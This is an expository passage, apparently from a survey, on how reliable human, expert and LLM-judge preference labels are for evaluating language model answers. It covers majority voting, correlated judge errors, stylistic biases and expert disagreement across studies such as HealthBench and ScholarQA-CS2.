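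Visitors' choices between two answers were steadier. Throughout 2024, voters who named a winner picked the generally stronger model about two thirds of the time, with no trend. A vote for the better answer therefore means much the same in January as in August, unlike a vote that both are bad.

### What a majority adds

Where several people judge each pair, researchers usually make the majority's choice the gold label. Suppose three raters each recognize the better answer with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

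p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.4% of the time (0.343 + 0.441). With five such raters the figure is 83.7%, and with nine it is 90.1%. If each rater is right less than half the time, the majority is right less often than a single rater. For example, if three raters are each right 40% of the time, which could happen on a question about a popular misconception, their majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

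These gains shrink when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose that on a share c of the pairs, all the raters respond to the same cue, such as a confident tone, and choose the same answer. They are right on 70% of these pairs, and on the rest they judge independently as before. The accuracy of a three-person majority is then

c × 0.70 + (1 − c) × 0.784

The table gives the results for larger groups too:

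| Share of pairs judged by a common cue (c) | 3 raters | 9 raters | Unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 90.1% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 76.3% | 85.1% | 92.5% |
| 0.5 | 74.2% | 80.1% | 85% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |

With c at 0.5, a panel of three gains 4.2 points over a single rater instead of 8.4. Adding more raters cannot raise accuracy above 85%, because all raters give the same wrong answer on 15% of the pairs. The labels on those pairs are unanimous, so a researcher who keeps only unanimous pairs will keep all of these errors.

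### Panels of LLM judges

Some researchers save money by letting several LLMs vote in place of people. Using models from different companies is supposed to make their errors independent. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine LLMs from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and the most common label served as gold.

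Kohli used a formula from survey sampling to estimate how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always fail on the same items. The share c in the table above equals φ. The nine LLMs had an average correlation of 0.391, so their votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited panel would be equivalent to about 2.6.

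The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. In a simulation that kept each judge's error pattern but made the errors independent, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

Combining judges from different companies helped little, since the two judges with the most similar errors were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more similar. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges, or estimating each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

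Part of the correlation may come from the gold labels. When people split 55 to 45, LLMs that all choose the minority label are counted as sharing an error, even if that label is defensible. But Kohli found similar results on RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs with predetermined answers. The nine judges were equivalent to two independent votes there, and their majority vote scored 92.7%, while the best single judge scored 95.5%.

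Human panels did better on the sentence tasks, where ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. That estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable, so it could fail to reflect habits that only some of them share.

A panel of LLM judges can also miss what people prefer. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, compares the majority vote of eight LLM judges with human preference labels that allow ties. The majority vote matched the human label on only about half of the pairs, fewer than a small model trained on human preferences did.

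### Confident tone

The majority-vote example used a confident tone as the common cue because there is good evidence that this tone misleads human raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers judge summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. One group scored each text from 1 to 5 by any standard they liked, and another marked specific errors in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

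In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority. They checked 300 of the texts themselves to estimate the true number of errors. Crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, and missed more when the tone was assertive.

Crowdworkers made the opposite mistake with the cautious texts. Compared with texts written with no instruction about tone, the cautious ones contained fewer factual errors by the researchers' count but more by the crowdworkers' count. They were often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Hosking and colleagues admit that their own checks are not strictly unbiased, but a difference in general strictness is unlikely to explain why the two counts moved in opposite directions.

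Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. This alone does not show that an assertive tone raises scores, because writers may have more reason to sound sure when their answers are better.

Normal screening did not prevent the problem. Every worker had a perfect approval record from earlier tasks. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes included a text written for a different request, and workers correctly rated it lower more than 97% of the time. They also rated these texts as less factual, although a text can be accurate without matching the request. A bad first impression seems to have affected judgments that should have been separate. Xu and colleagues saw a related tendency in WebGPT's workers, whose written reasons relied more on conciseness and specific detail than the experts' reasons did.

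### Length, formatting and order

Longer answers often win human votes. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of the 999 votes that had a winner. In an analysis of formatting and length together, lists and bold text were more strongly associated with winning than length was. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzes about 137,000 votes from compar:IA, a French arena with government backing, where bold text and a varied vocabulary were the most consistent correlates of winning.

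Other collections show almost no effect of length. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the preferred answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. In *SocialArena* (2026), which compares models at role-playing, the winning reply was the longer one 51% of the time. Its annotators followed detailed criteria and had to justify every choice in writing, which may have made them less likely to judge replies by their appearance. However, the two replies typically differed by only three tokens (words or pieces of words), so the annotators had little extra length to reward.

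As with upvotes, a preference for longer or more heavily formatted answers isn't necessarily a bias. Arena's operators have adjusted their rankings for length and formatting, but this removes any advantage from style, even when the style made an answer clearer. According to *compar:IA* (2026), the French arena's dataset paper, some visitors may vote without reading both answers carefully, and a faster reply may seem more reliable. To tell whether formatting helps readers or distracts them, researchers would need to vary it while keeping the answer's content the same.

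Position bias seems mild when people compare only two answers. SocialArena's annotators chose the second answer in 43.6% of comparisons and the first in 39.2%, so they chose the second about 53% of the time when they picked a winner. The Mechanical Turk workers who saw two answers without scores also chose the second answer more often.

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), human raters chose the first and second answers almost exactly equally often, while three LLM judges favored the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second more than 60% of the time. The even split is evidence against position bias in the human raters only if they saw the answers in the same random order as the judges.

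Showing the answers in random order keeps position bias from favoring one model over another, but a rater who chose an answer because of its position on the screen still leaves a wrong label in the data.

### What a majority label discards

WebGPT and Chatbot Arena collect one judgment for nearly every pair, so their labels cannot show where people would have disagreed. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgments behind two other datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared the answers in each of 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each answer on its own, from 1 to 5.

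The researchers called a pair divergent if raters preferred different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who thought it significantly better.

A majority vote produces the same label whether five raters split 3 to 2 or 5 to 0, and it counts strong and weak preferences equally. An evaluator that sides with two of the five raters therefore loses as much credit as one that picks an answer nobody preferred.

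An LLM judge's verdicts do not restore the missing information. Zhang and colleagues used the judging instructions from Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from Arena questions, and allowed the judge to declare ties. On MultiPref, the judge named a winner in 73.8% of the divergent pairs and in 73.1% of the pairs where no rater opposed the majority's choice, so a firm verdict was almost no indication of whether people would agree with it.

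Preference models have the same weakness if they give each answer a single score. Zhang and colleagues trained a model that predicts a mean and a variance for each answer's score, where the variance represents how much people differ. The difference between two answers' scores then also has a distribution. The model treats differences between −0.5 and 0.5 as ties and larger ones in either direction as a preference for one answer.

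Suppose the mean difference is 1 in favor of the first answer. If the standard deviation is 0.5, about 84% of people should prefer the first answer, 16% should call it a tie, and almost nobody should prefer the second. If the standard deviation is 2, about 60% should prefer the first, 17% should call it a tie, and 23% should prefer the second. The majority label is the same in both cases, even though nearly a quarter of people prefer the second answer in the second case.

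On MultiPref, this model matched individual raters' choices 66.4% of the time, compared with 66.3% for an ordinary preference model trained on majority labels, so keeping the individual votes did not reduce accuracy. This model was also better at finding disagreement. Given one pair with strongly opposed raters and one with high agreement, it identified the first as more divisive 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the ordinary model. It still often failed to recognize the divisive pair.

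*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training on all the annotators' labels because a single label forces a model to express false confidence about ambiguous items. The same idea can also apply to testing evaluators. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) uses the full distribution of human labels as the target for a panel of LLMs. If people divide 60 to 40, a panel that votes unanimously for the more popular label matches the majority but gets the distribution wrong.

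### Mistakes and differences in taste

Taking a majority vote makes most sense if every pair has a correct label that raters sometimes miss. A dissenting vote is then an error, which enough independent votes will outweigh. Statisticians have refined this approach since the 1970s by estimating each rater's error rate and giving more weight to reliable raters.

Zhang and colleagues argue that most dissent instead comes from people wanting different things. In one MultiPref example, someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discusses factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Two readers can disagree about which answer is better even if neither answer is wrong.

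Three of the researchers looked for the causes of disagreement in 50 divergent pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, and these were the main ones apart from disputes over refusals:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Question open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
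| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Factual and other errors | 14% | 24% |

These shares are rough because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts, and their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of just under 0.6. An obvious difference in length may not be the reason for anyone's choice. Factual errors are harder to spot, as the crowdworkers in the experiment on tone showed, so some disagreements that look like matters of taste may come from a mistake that only one rater noticed.

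Both explanations can apply to the same votes. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement between their experts to questions with no single correct answer, but the additional disagreement between visitors and experts mainly to errors the visitors missed.

Zhang and colleagues recommend testing an evaluator's general ability only on pairs where people agree. The evaluator would then not lose credit for siding with a reasonable minority. For long-form answers, however, this would also remove many pairs in which two correct explanations differ in depth or style, and users need help choosing between those too.

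Someone with better sources can settle a disagreement about a fact, but when raters disagree about how much detail an explanation needs, more votes only give a more exact estimate of how that group is divided. Unless the instructions specify who the answer is for, a group of beginners and a group of engineers could produce opposite majority labels for the same pair of answers without anyone making a mistake.

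## Expert judgments and why experts disagree

Experts can settle some disagreements that ordinary raters cannot. A physicist can tell whether an explanation of loudspeakers is right, while a crowd worker may have only its tone to go by. Researchers often treat expert labels as the best gold available and use them to check both cheaper labels and evaluators. But experts also disagree with each other, and their written reasons suggest that many of these disagreements are not about facts.

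### Thirteen experts in seven fields

Xu and colleagues hired their experts through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Candidates needed at least a bachelor's degree in the field and work experience in it. Thirty-five people took a paid trial, but only 13 qualified and were willing to continue with such demanding work.

The questions came from Explain Like I'm Five and a Reddit history forum. In 65 pairs, people had written both answers, and one had more upvotes. In the other 75, a highly upvoted human answer was paired with one from GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. The experts made 260 judgments on the 140 pairs and wrote a paragraph explaining each choice.

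| Field | Experts | Kappa | Preferred GPT-3 to the human answer | Preferred the higher-voted human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 3 | 0.65 | 24.4% | 80% |
| Biology | 3 | 0.52 | 53.3% | 76.7% |
| Chemistry | 1 | – | 50% | 70% |
| Law | 1 | – | 90% | 60% |
| Economics | 2 | 0.40 | 90% | 60% |
| Physics | 2 | 0.50 | 65% | 50% |
| Technology | 1 | – | 60% | 40% |
| Average | | | 61.8% | 62.4% |

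The averages give every field equal weight. Counting every judgment equally raises the preference for higher-voted answers slightly, to about 64%, but lowers the preference for GPT-3 to about 54%. Historians supplied nearly a third of the judgments on GPT-3's answers and usually preferred the human ones.

Differences between the fields are even less certain. Each field had ten pairs of human answers, except history, which had five. The 40% for technology comes from one person, who chose the higher-voted answer in four of ten pairs. Ten coin tosses would match the votes four times or fewer 38% of the time. The 80% for history comes from three people judging the same five pairs. Even with all 65 pairs combined, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the experts' true rate of agreeing with the votes could be anywhere from about 50% to 74%.

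The kappa values are just as fragile, and they exist only for the four fields with more than one expert. If the experts chose the first and second answers about equally often, a kappa of 0.40 means the two economists agreed on 14 of their 20 pairs, and the physicists' 0.50 means they agreed on 15 of 20, one pair more.

An evaluator can also score well on expert labels by following a crude rule. Always choosing the longer answer did almost as well on these labels as the best trained evaluator, and the one-point gap between them amounts to one or two of the 129 pairs. The experts may not have been rewarding length itself, because half of the human answers had no more than 75 words and a longer one could more easily cover the whole question. The trained evaluator was a fine-tuned GPT-3 model, so its score is weak evidence of how well current evaluators would do. But any new evaluator that simply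 prefers longer answers would still score well on these labels.

### What experts notice

Xu and colleagues compared 50 of the experts' explanations for their choices with 50 that crowd workers had written for WebGPT. Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations, and crowd workers in 20. Experts named completeness as the deciding factor in 12, and crowd workers in 6. Both groups named ease of understanding as the deciding factor most often, and did so equally often.

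In one pair about blood clots, a Reddit user wrote from experience that blood thinners help the body break down clots faster. An expert rejected this because thinners do not dissolve clots. In another pair, about why people go bald on top, an expert preferred an answer that gave hormonal and environmental causes to one that gave a single theory, but pointed out that both answers left out heredity, the main cause. Someone who knew only what the two answers said could not have noticed the omission.

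The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the groups. The experts' form included instructions to comment on factual errors and on whether each answer covered the whole question. Their explanations were also over three times as long, which left more room to mention any given issue. The two groups judged answers to different questions as well.

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared 25 pairs of answers in their own field. GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 wrote the answers. Ten people without special training judged the same pairs in each field, and so did GPT-4 as an LLM judge.

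| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 with experts, when told to act as one | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay users | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 with lay users, when told to act as an expert | 76% | 76% |

GPT-4 would look considerably better on a benchmark with lay labels than on one with expert labels for the same answers. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that models may judge as lay people do because developers train them mostly on lay people's preferences.

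All the figures for GPT-4 correspond to whole numbers out of 25. If each was calculated on 25 questions, telling GPT-4 to act as an expert changed the result on only one question in each field, and the gap between lay users and experts was four or five questions. The study also compared the answers on separate qualities such as clarity and accuracy, but each of those percentages seems to be based on about ten questions, too few to show which qualities GPT-4 judges well.

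The written reasons are more informative. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told someone with a few vague symptoms which disorder they probably had. GPT-4 often overlooked such risks and tended to repeat details from the answers. It also treated the more detailed answer as the clearer one, while experts often wanted a short answer that would not overwhelm a client.

### Ranking systems and checking criteria

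Current systems can write research reports that cite dozens of papers, and these take experts even longer to judge than forum answers. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, examined ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI made of real computer science questions. Its LLM judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores each report on four qualities and averages the scores:

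- Coverage: how many of the necessary points the report includes.
- Relevance: how many of its paragraphs address the question.
- Citation recall: how many of its claims have full support from the sources cited.
- Citation precision: how many of its citations support the claims they accompany.

Five experts, four of them with doctorates, read reports from three systems at a time and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals based on their own idea of quality, with ties allowed. Two experts ranked the reports for each of 200 questions. The three reports for each question form three pairs, so the study has 600 pairs.

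The experts agreed on 55.0% of the pairs, counting a tie as a third verdict. The LLM judge agreed with them on 51.6%, and on 62.4% of the pairs where both experts gave the same verdict. Hwang and colleagues write that expert agreement rises to 82.9% if a pair earns half credit when only one expert calls it a tie. This cannot be right, since even half credit for every disagreement would raise 55.0% only to 77.5%. The figure would fit if those pairs earned full credit, which would mean that the experts named opposite winners in about 17% of pairs.

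The judge did better at ranking the six systems. It and the experts put the same system first and the same one last, and they agreed on the order of 11 of the 15 pairs. Three of the four disagreements involved Elicit, a commercial research assistant that the judge ranked second and the experts fifth.

A judge can rank systems well despite many mistakes on single reports because some of the mistakes cancel out. Suppose experts prefer system A's report to system B's on 70% of questions, and a judge picks the experts' choice 60% of the time, with random errors. The judge will choose A on 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of questions. Over 100 questions, it has about a 76% chance of preferring A more often than B, and over 1,000 questions, more than 99%. The judge's errors on Elicit did not cancel out because they mostly favored the same system. The experts may also have marked Elicit down because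 the researchers converted all reports to one format, which could have made Elicit's harder to follow.

The same preferences were much less useful for checking the judge's four separate scores. Its relevance score matched the experts' preference only 34.5% of the time. The score may measure relevance badly, or the experts may have chosen reports for other reasons. To separate these explanations, Hwang and colleagues had experts judge each quality directly by marking irrelevant paragraphs, rating coverage and checking citations before they gave an overall ranking.

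They did this in two settings. In one, four "near-experts" chose existing questions within or close to their specialty, giving 60 pairs. In the other, all five experts wrote their own questions on topics they knew intimately, giving 75 pairs. The table shows how often the judge's score for each quality picked the same report as the experts' overall preference, and how often it matched their judgment of that quality:

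| Judge's score | Near-experts, overall | Near-experts, same quality | Question writers, overall | Question writers, same quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |

The coverage score seems to have almost no relation to experts' overall preferences, but it matches their judgments of coverage in well over half the pairs. The result for citation precision hardly changed, perhaps because the experts and the judge had checked different claims. When 15 other researchers checked a fixed set of 80 claims, they agreed with the judge 75% of the time on whether a citation supported a claim and 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support. When they disagreed, the judge was usually more lenient.

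Hwang and colleagues recommend using overall preferences to check how a benchmark ranks systems, and direct judgments of each quality to check its score for that quality. They also conclude that LLM judges resemble near-experts more than people with deep knowledge of a topic, because the judge's overall score agreed with 65.0% of the near-experts' preferences and 57.3% of the question writers'. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker because the samples are small and a different system took Elicit's place in the second setting.

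Agreement among experts also depends on which answers they compare. When Hwang and colleagues kept only the comparisons between the best and worst of the six systems, the experts agreed with each other 73.1% of the time and the judge agreed with the experts 83.7% of the time. For comparisons between the two best systems, these figures fell to 55.3% and 43.4%. Expert agreement on a benchmark can therefore be high simply because its answers differ widely in quality.

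### Physicians judging one criterion at a time

In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, physicians decide only whether an answer meets a single written criterion, not whether it is better than another answer. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. In 22.5% of cases, the physicians who judged the same answer by the same criterion did not all agree.

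The physicians agreed in about 77.5% of cases, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance. They said that the criterion was met 77% of the time, and two physicians who each said so at random at that rate would agree in 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%, of cases. Nearly all cases had exactly two physicians, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or 0.36. Asking for only a yes or no on one criterion did not by itself produce strong agreement.

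OpenAI's own report gives agreement of 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and models. It also uses macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights performance on "met" and "not met" equally, so a grader cannot do well by always choosing the more common verdict. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 as a grader. Physicians compared with each other scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme.

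Differences in how strict physicians are explain little of their disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in decisions and the criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% comes from particular combinations of physician, criterion and answer, or from chance. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data cannot show how much of this remainder comes from physicians who would judge a case differently the second time.

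Unclear questions were one avoidable cause of disagreement. A separate panel of physicians had labelled some of the questions by type of uncertainty. The physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Physicians can apparently agree that an answer handles an open medical question well, but have more trouble when they must guess the patient's circumstances. But clearer questions would help only a little, because these labels explain about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

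Later benchmarks in other languages have found similar limits on agreement between physicians. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, two physicians judged the same 911 items and reached a kappa of 0.512. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions about Chinese medical answers. Agreement depended on which model had written the answer. The groups had low agreement on 5% to 7% of cases for three models, but on about 28% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

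### Judges that agree with experts more than experts do

Studies sometimes find that an LLM judge agrees with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time on average, while the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, agreed with individual experts 68% of the time.

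A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other without knowing more than they do. Suppose each expert independently picks the better report 70% of the time. Two experts will agree in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases, when both are right or both are wrong. A judge that always picked the better report would agree with each expert 70% of the time. The result therefore fits a judge that is close to the experts' common view, but it could also be luck, since with only ten pairs the judge's true agreement could be from 54% to 80%.

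Combining expert labels into one has a similar effect. In *JHealthBench-L*, the two physicians' decisions had a balanced F1 (macro F1) of 0.756 with each other, but 0.858 and 0.898 with the final label that settled their disagreements. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, compares two LLM judges with the average of two experts' ratings. It warns that higher agreement with such an average does not mean the judges outperform people.

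### The same subject, with and without agreement

Agreement between experts can vary considerably within one subject, such as mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses on eight aspects of safety and quality. The study measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when ratings vary mainly because the responses differ, and near 0 when they vary mainly because of the raters or chance. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the 0.40 that researchers usually regard as the minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm.

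The psychiatrists had the same instructions and a calibrated scale, so vague guidelines probably don't fully explain their disagreement. In interviews, each described a consistent approach. One put safety first, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasized the person's culture. Two psychiatrists' average ratings differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Averaging such ratings can produce a label that none of the three would agree with.

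*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) found a reliability of about 0.77 among clinicians who rated how chatbots responded to users at risk of suicide. GPT-4o reached 0.81 when compared with the clinicians' consensus. The clinicians rated, among other things, whether the chatbot guided the user to human care and whether it stayed within the limits of what an AI should do. Such ratings may depend less on clinical philosophy. Reliability coefficients also tend to be higher when the responses differ widely in quality, so the two results may partly reflect different sets of responses.

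Experts can also agree more on one quality than on another. The two experts in *What Users Cannot See* had a kappa of 0.80 on how well a response soothed the user, 0.69 on how well it helped the user see the situation differently, and only 0.40 on how well it endorsed the user's view. Asking experts to rate each quality separately can therefore show which judgments are reliable, but it doesn't make all of them reliable.

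### Does an overall best answer exist?

The advantage of expert labels in accuracy is clearest when an answer contains a mistake. The expert who knew that blood thinners do not dissolve clots had a reason that another physician could check, and the answer would be wrong however many upvotes it received. Researchers testing whether an evaluator can recognize errors therefore need labels from people who can recognize them.

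Xu and colleagues argue that judging which answer is better overall takes more than knowledge of the subject. Two physicists can both understand how loudspeakers work and still disagree about whether an imperfect but helpful analogy makes an answer better. In this view, neither has made a mistake, because physics doesn't determine how much accuracy a reader should give up for clarity.

Different weights can reverse a preference even when two experts see exactly the same strengths and weaknesses. In this invented example, Expert 1 gives accuracy 70% of the weight and clarity 30%, and Expert 2 does the opposite:

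| | Accuracy | Clarity | Expert 1's total | Expert 2's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 2 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Answer B | 3 | 5 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

Expert 1 prefers A and Expert 2 prefers B. Hiring more experts would not settle which of them is right.

*JudgeProfile* offers evidence that real disagreements often work this way. Seven people judged 21 pairs of answers on which LLM judges had disagreed. They agreed on which answer was better 57.6% of the time, but they agreed on which had more of a given quality 92.8% of the time. LLM judges showed the same pattern on a much larger scale. For one pair about home workouts, 19 LLM judges split 11 to 8 over which answer was better. All 19 found the second answer more specific, and all 18 with a consistent view on insight found the first more insightful.

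The human sample is small, and it is easier to say which answer is more specific than which is better. Agreement was also much lower on some of the most important qualities. When two LLM judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, and on which had the more correct final answer only 66.0% of the time. Judges may therefore sometimes disagree about which answer is better because they disagree about the facts, which an expert who knows enough could settle.

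Expert labels can be less firm than a benchmark makes them look. Hwang and colleagues showed experts 151 passages on which they had disagreed with the LLM judge about relevance, along with the judge's reasons where it had given any. The experts kept their original verdict only about 15% to 17% of the time. Otherwise they accepted the judge's verdict or said the difference was a matter of opinion. Near-experts switched more often, while experts who had written the questions were more likely to call the difference subjective. The judge's reasons may have swayed some of them.

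Experts may also change their minds without any prompting. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had experts score business proposals, then rescore some of them about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same. The rest moved by one point, which is enough to reverse a preference between two proposals with similar scores. Lin and colleagues do not say how many scores this covers, and the percentages would fit as few as eight.

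### Separate criteria and what they cost

If much of the disagreement comes from weighing qualities differently, researchers can ask experts to judge each quality separately and decide later how to weigh them. Xu and colleagues recommend this for long answers, and their tests show that relying on an overall label can lead researchers to discard a useful evaluator. QAFactEval, a metric that checks whether a source supports a text, matched people's overall preference between WebGPT's answers and human ones 50% of the time, no better than chance. But it matched their judgments of factual accuracy 69% of the time, more often than any other metric tested.

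Separate labels also keep information that a single preference loses. Two biologists in the same study compared two explanations of how sperm cells come to carry an X or a Y chromosome, and both preferred the first. One thought that the two said almost the same thing and liked the example in the first. The other thought that the second lacked necessary detail. Their preference labels agree, although the biologists disagreed about whether the second explanation was adequate.

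Collecting this information takes time. In Hwang and colleagues' study, experts took 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports by overall preference, and 90 minutes when they also judged each quality. At their average pay of $31 an hour, a comparison costs about $47 with the quality judgments and about $25 without them. A project with a fixed budget could therefore collect only roughly half as many comparisons if it included those judgments, and expert studies are already small.

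Raters also don't always judge each quality separately. Jafari and colleagues found that the psychiatrists in their study relied more on a general sense of risk than on distinctions among the eight aspects they were rating. Eight ratings can then reflect nearly the same judgment. A list of criteria may also leave out something that experts care about. The experts who judged research reports, for example, differed in how much weight they gave to organization and flow, which ScholarQA-CS2 does not score.

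Writing down what experts say they value may not solve this either. Lin and colleagues asked nine experts to describe how they scored the business proposals, then tried to make a language model reproduce each expert's scores. Adding the expert's stated criteria to information about their background made the model less accurate for seven of the nine and more accurate for only one. The experts may have been unable to put all their reasons into words, or may have come up with new ones, since they answered the questionnaire after scoring. But the study used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and an editing method designed for inserting facts, which may partly explain the failure.

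Finally, a system that has to choose one answer needs weights for combining the separate scores. *JudgeProfile* learned them from existing labels, which raised the average agreement of 21 LLM judges with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. The weights reproduce the preferences of whoever made the labels, so choosing a dataset also means choosing whose preferences the evaluator will follow. Those preferences can conflict. In one of the paper's datasets the preferred answers tend to be wordier, and in another they tend to be less wordy.

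## Labels tied to reference answers, rubrics and planted errors

Two experts who weigh accuracy and clarity differently can prefer different answers without either being wrong. Some researchers avoid this problem by asking raters a narrower question, such as which answer covers more of a reference text or which rubric items each answer satisfies. Others build pairs of answers in which they know one is worse.

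### Counting what a reference contains

LFQA-E, the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, has 1,618 questions and 7,323 comparisons between two answers (6,130 in English and 1,193 in Chinese). Each question comes with a reference answer. Raters list the pieces of information in the reference that someone would need to answer the question, then look for each piece in both answers. They disregard fluency and irrelevant content. The answer that covers the list more fully or more accurately wins. If the two are about equal, the rater declares a tie.

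One question asks why kidney stone pain does not get worse when the patient drinks a lot. According to the reference answer, extra fluid produces more urine, which pushes the stone out. One answer says that the extra fluid keeps the stone from getting stuck. The other begins "It does" and recalls the writer's own hospital stays. The first answer wins because it contains part of the reference's explanation. The second was unlikely to win even if its writer was right about the pain, because the reference is based on the question's premise that drinking does not make the pain worse.

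Ten annotators with relevant backgrounds judged the pairs, after each had reached 90% consistency on a trial set of 35 records. Two annotators judged each pair independently, with a kappa of about 0.65, meaning they gave the same verdict on roughly four pairs in five. In the expert study by Xu and colleagues, only the historians agreed as well. Some of this agreement comes from admitting only people who apply the instructions in the same way. Annotators received $2 for a question with four to six comparisons. Each comparison took about seven minutes, so they earned roughly $3 to $4 an hour, which may have discouraged careful counting.

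The Chinese references are model answers that teachers and professors wrote for practice exams. The English ones began as the top-ranked replies on the subreddit Explain Like I'm Five. Two annotators checked each reference, and Fan and colleagues dropped it if either found it invalid. They write that the remaining references cover every key point, but annotators were only told to reject replies that were wrong, irrelevant, vague or otherwise unhelpful. The check removes bad references but doesn't add points that a popular answer left out, so Reddit votes still influence which points count.

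The reference answer to a question about how police find a fugitive mentions relatives and friends, local television, license plate scanners and social media. One answer adds tracking dogs and the other adds roadblocks, but neither gets credit for the addition. Reddit users may avoid repeating earlier replies, so an answer that usefully adds to the reference can look like one that misses the point.

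Fan and colleagues also had GPT-4o clean up and paraphrase the human answers, telling it to make them wordier without adding information. They checked 100 paraphrases and found only one that added a key point. But their published example seems to contain another addition. A student explaining why the environment of Guizhou Province is fragile wrote only "Serious soil erosion", and the paraphrase says the erosion has severely depleted the land. A rater who counts pieces of information could credit the student with a consequence that GPT-4o added.

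### How evaluators do with the reference in hand

To obtain a human baseline, Fan and colleagues hired three more annotators, all with doctorates, who followed the same instructions. The table shows how often they and several evaluators matched the gold labels, with ties included:

| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators with doctorates | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Auto-J, a small model trained to judge | 66.8% | 51.9% |
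| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 53.2% |
| ChatEval, in which several copies of GPT-4o debate | 70.7% | 49.9% |
| o1-mini | 62.9% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5 | 64.8% | 60.1% |
| ROUGE | 55.5% | 49.7% |
| Choosing the longer answer | 42.8% | 52.6% |

Auto-J had the best English score in the main comparison. The ChatEval and GPT-5 results come from an additional test. GPT-5, the newest of these models, is more than a year old, so the table is weak evidence of how current models would do.

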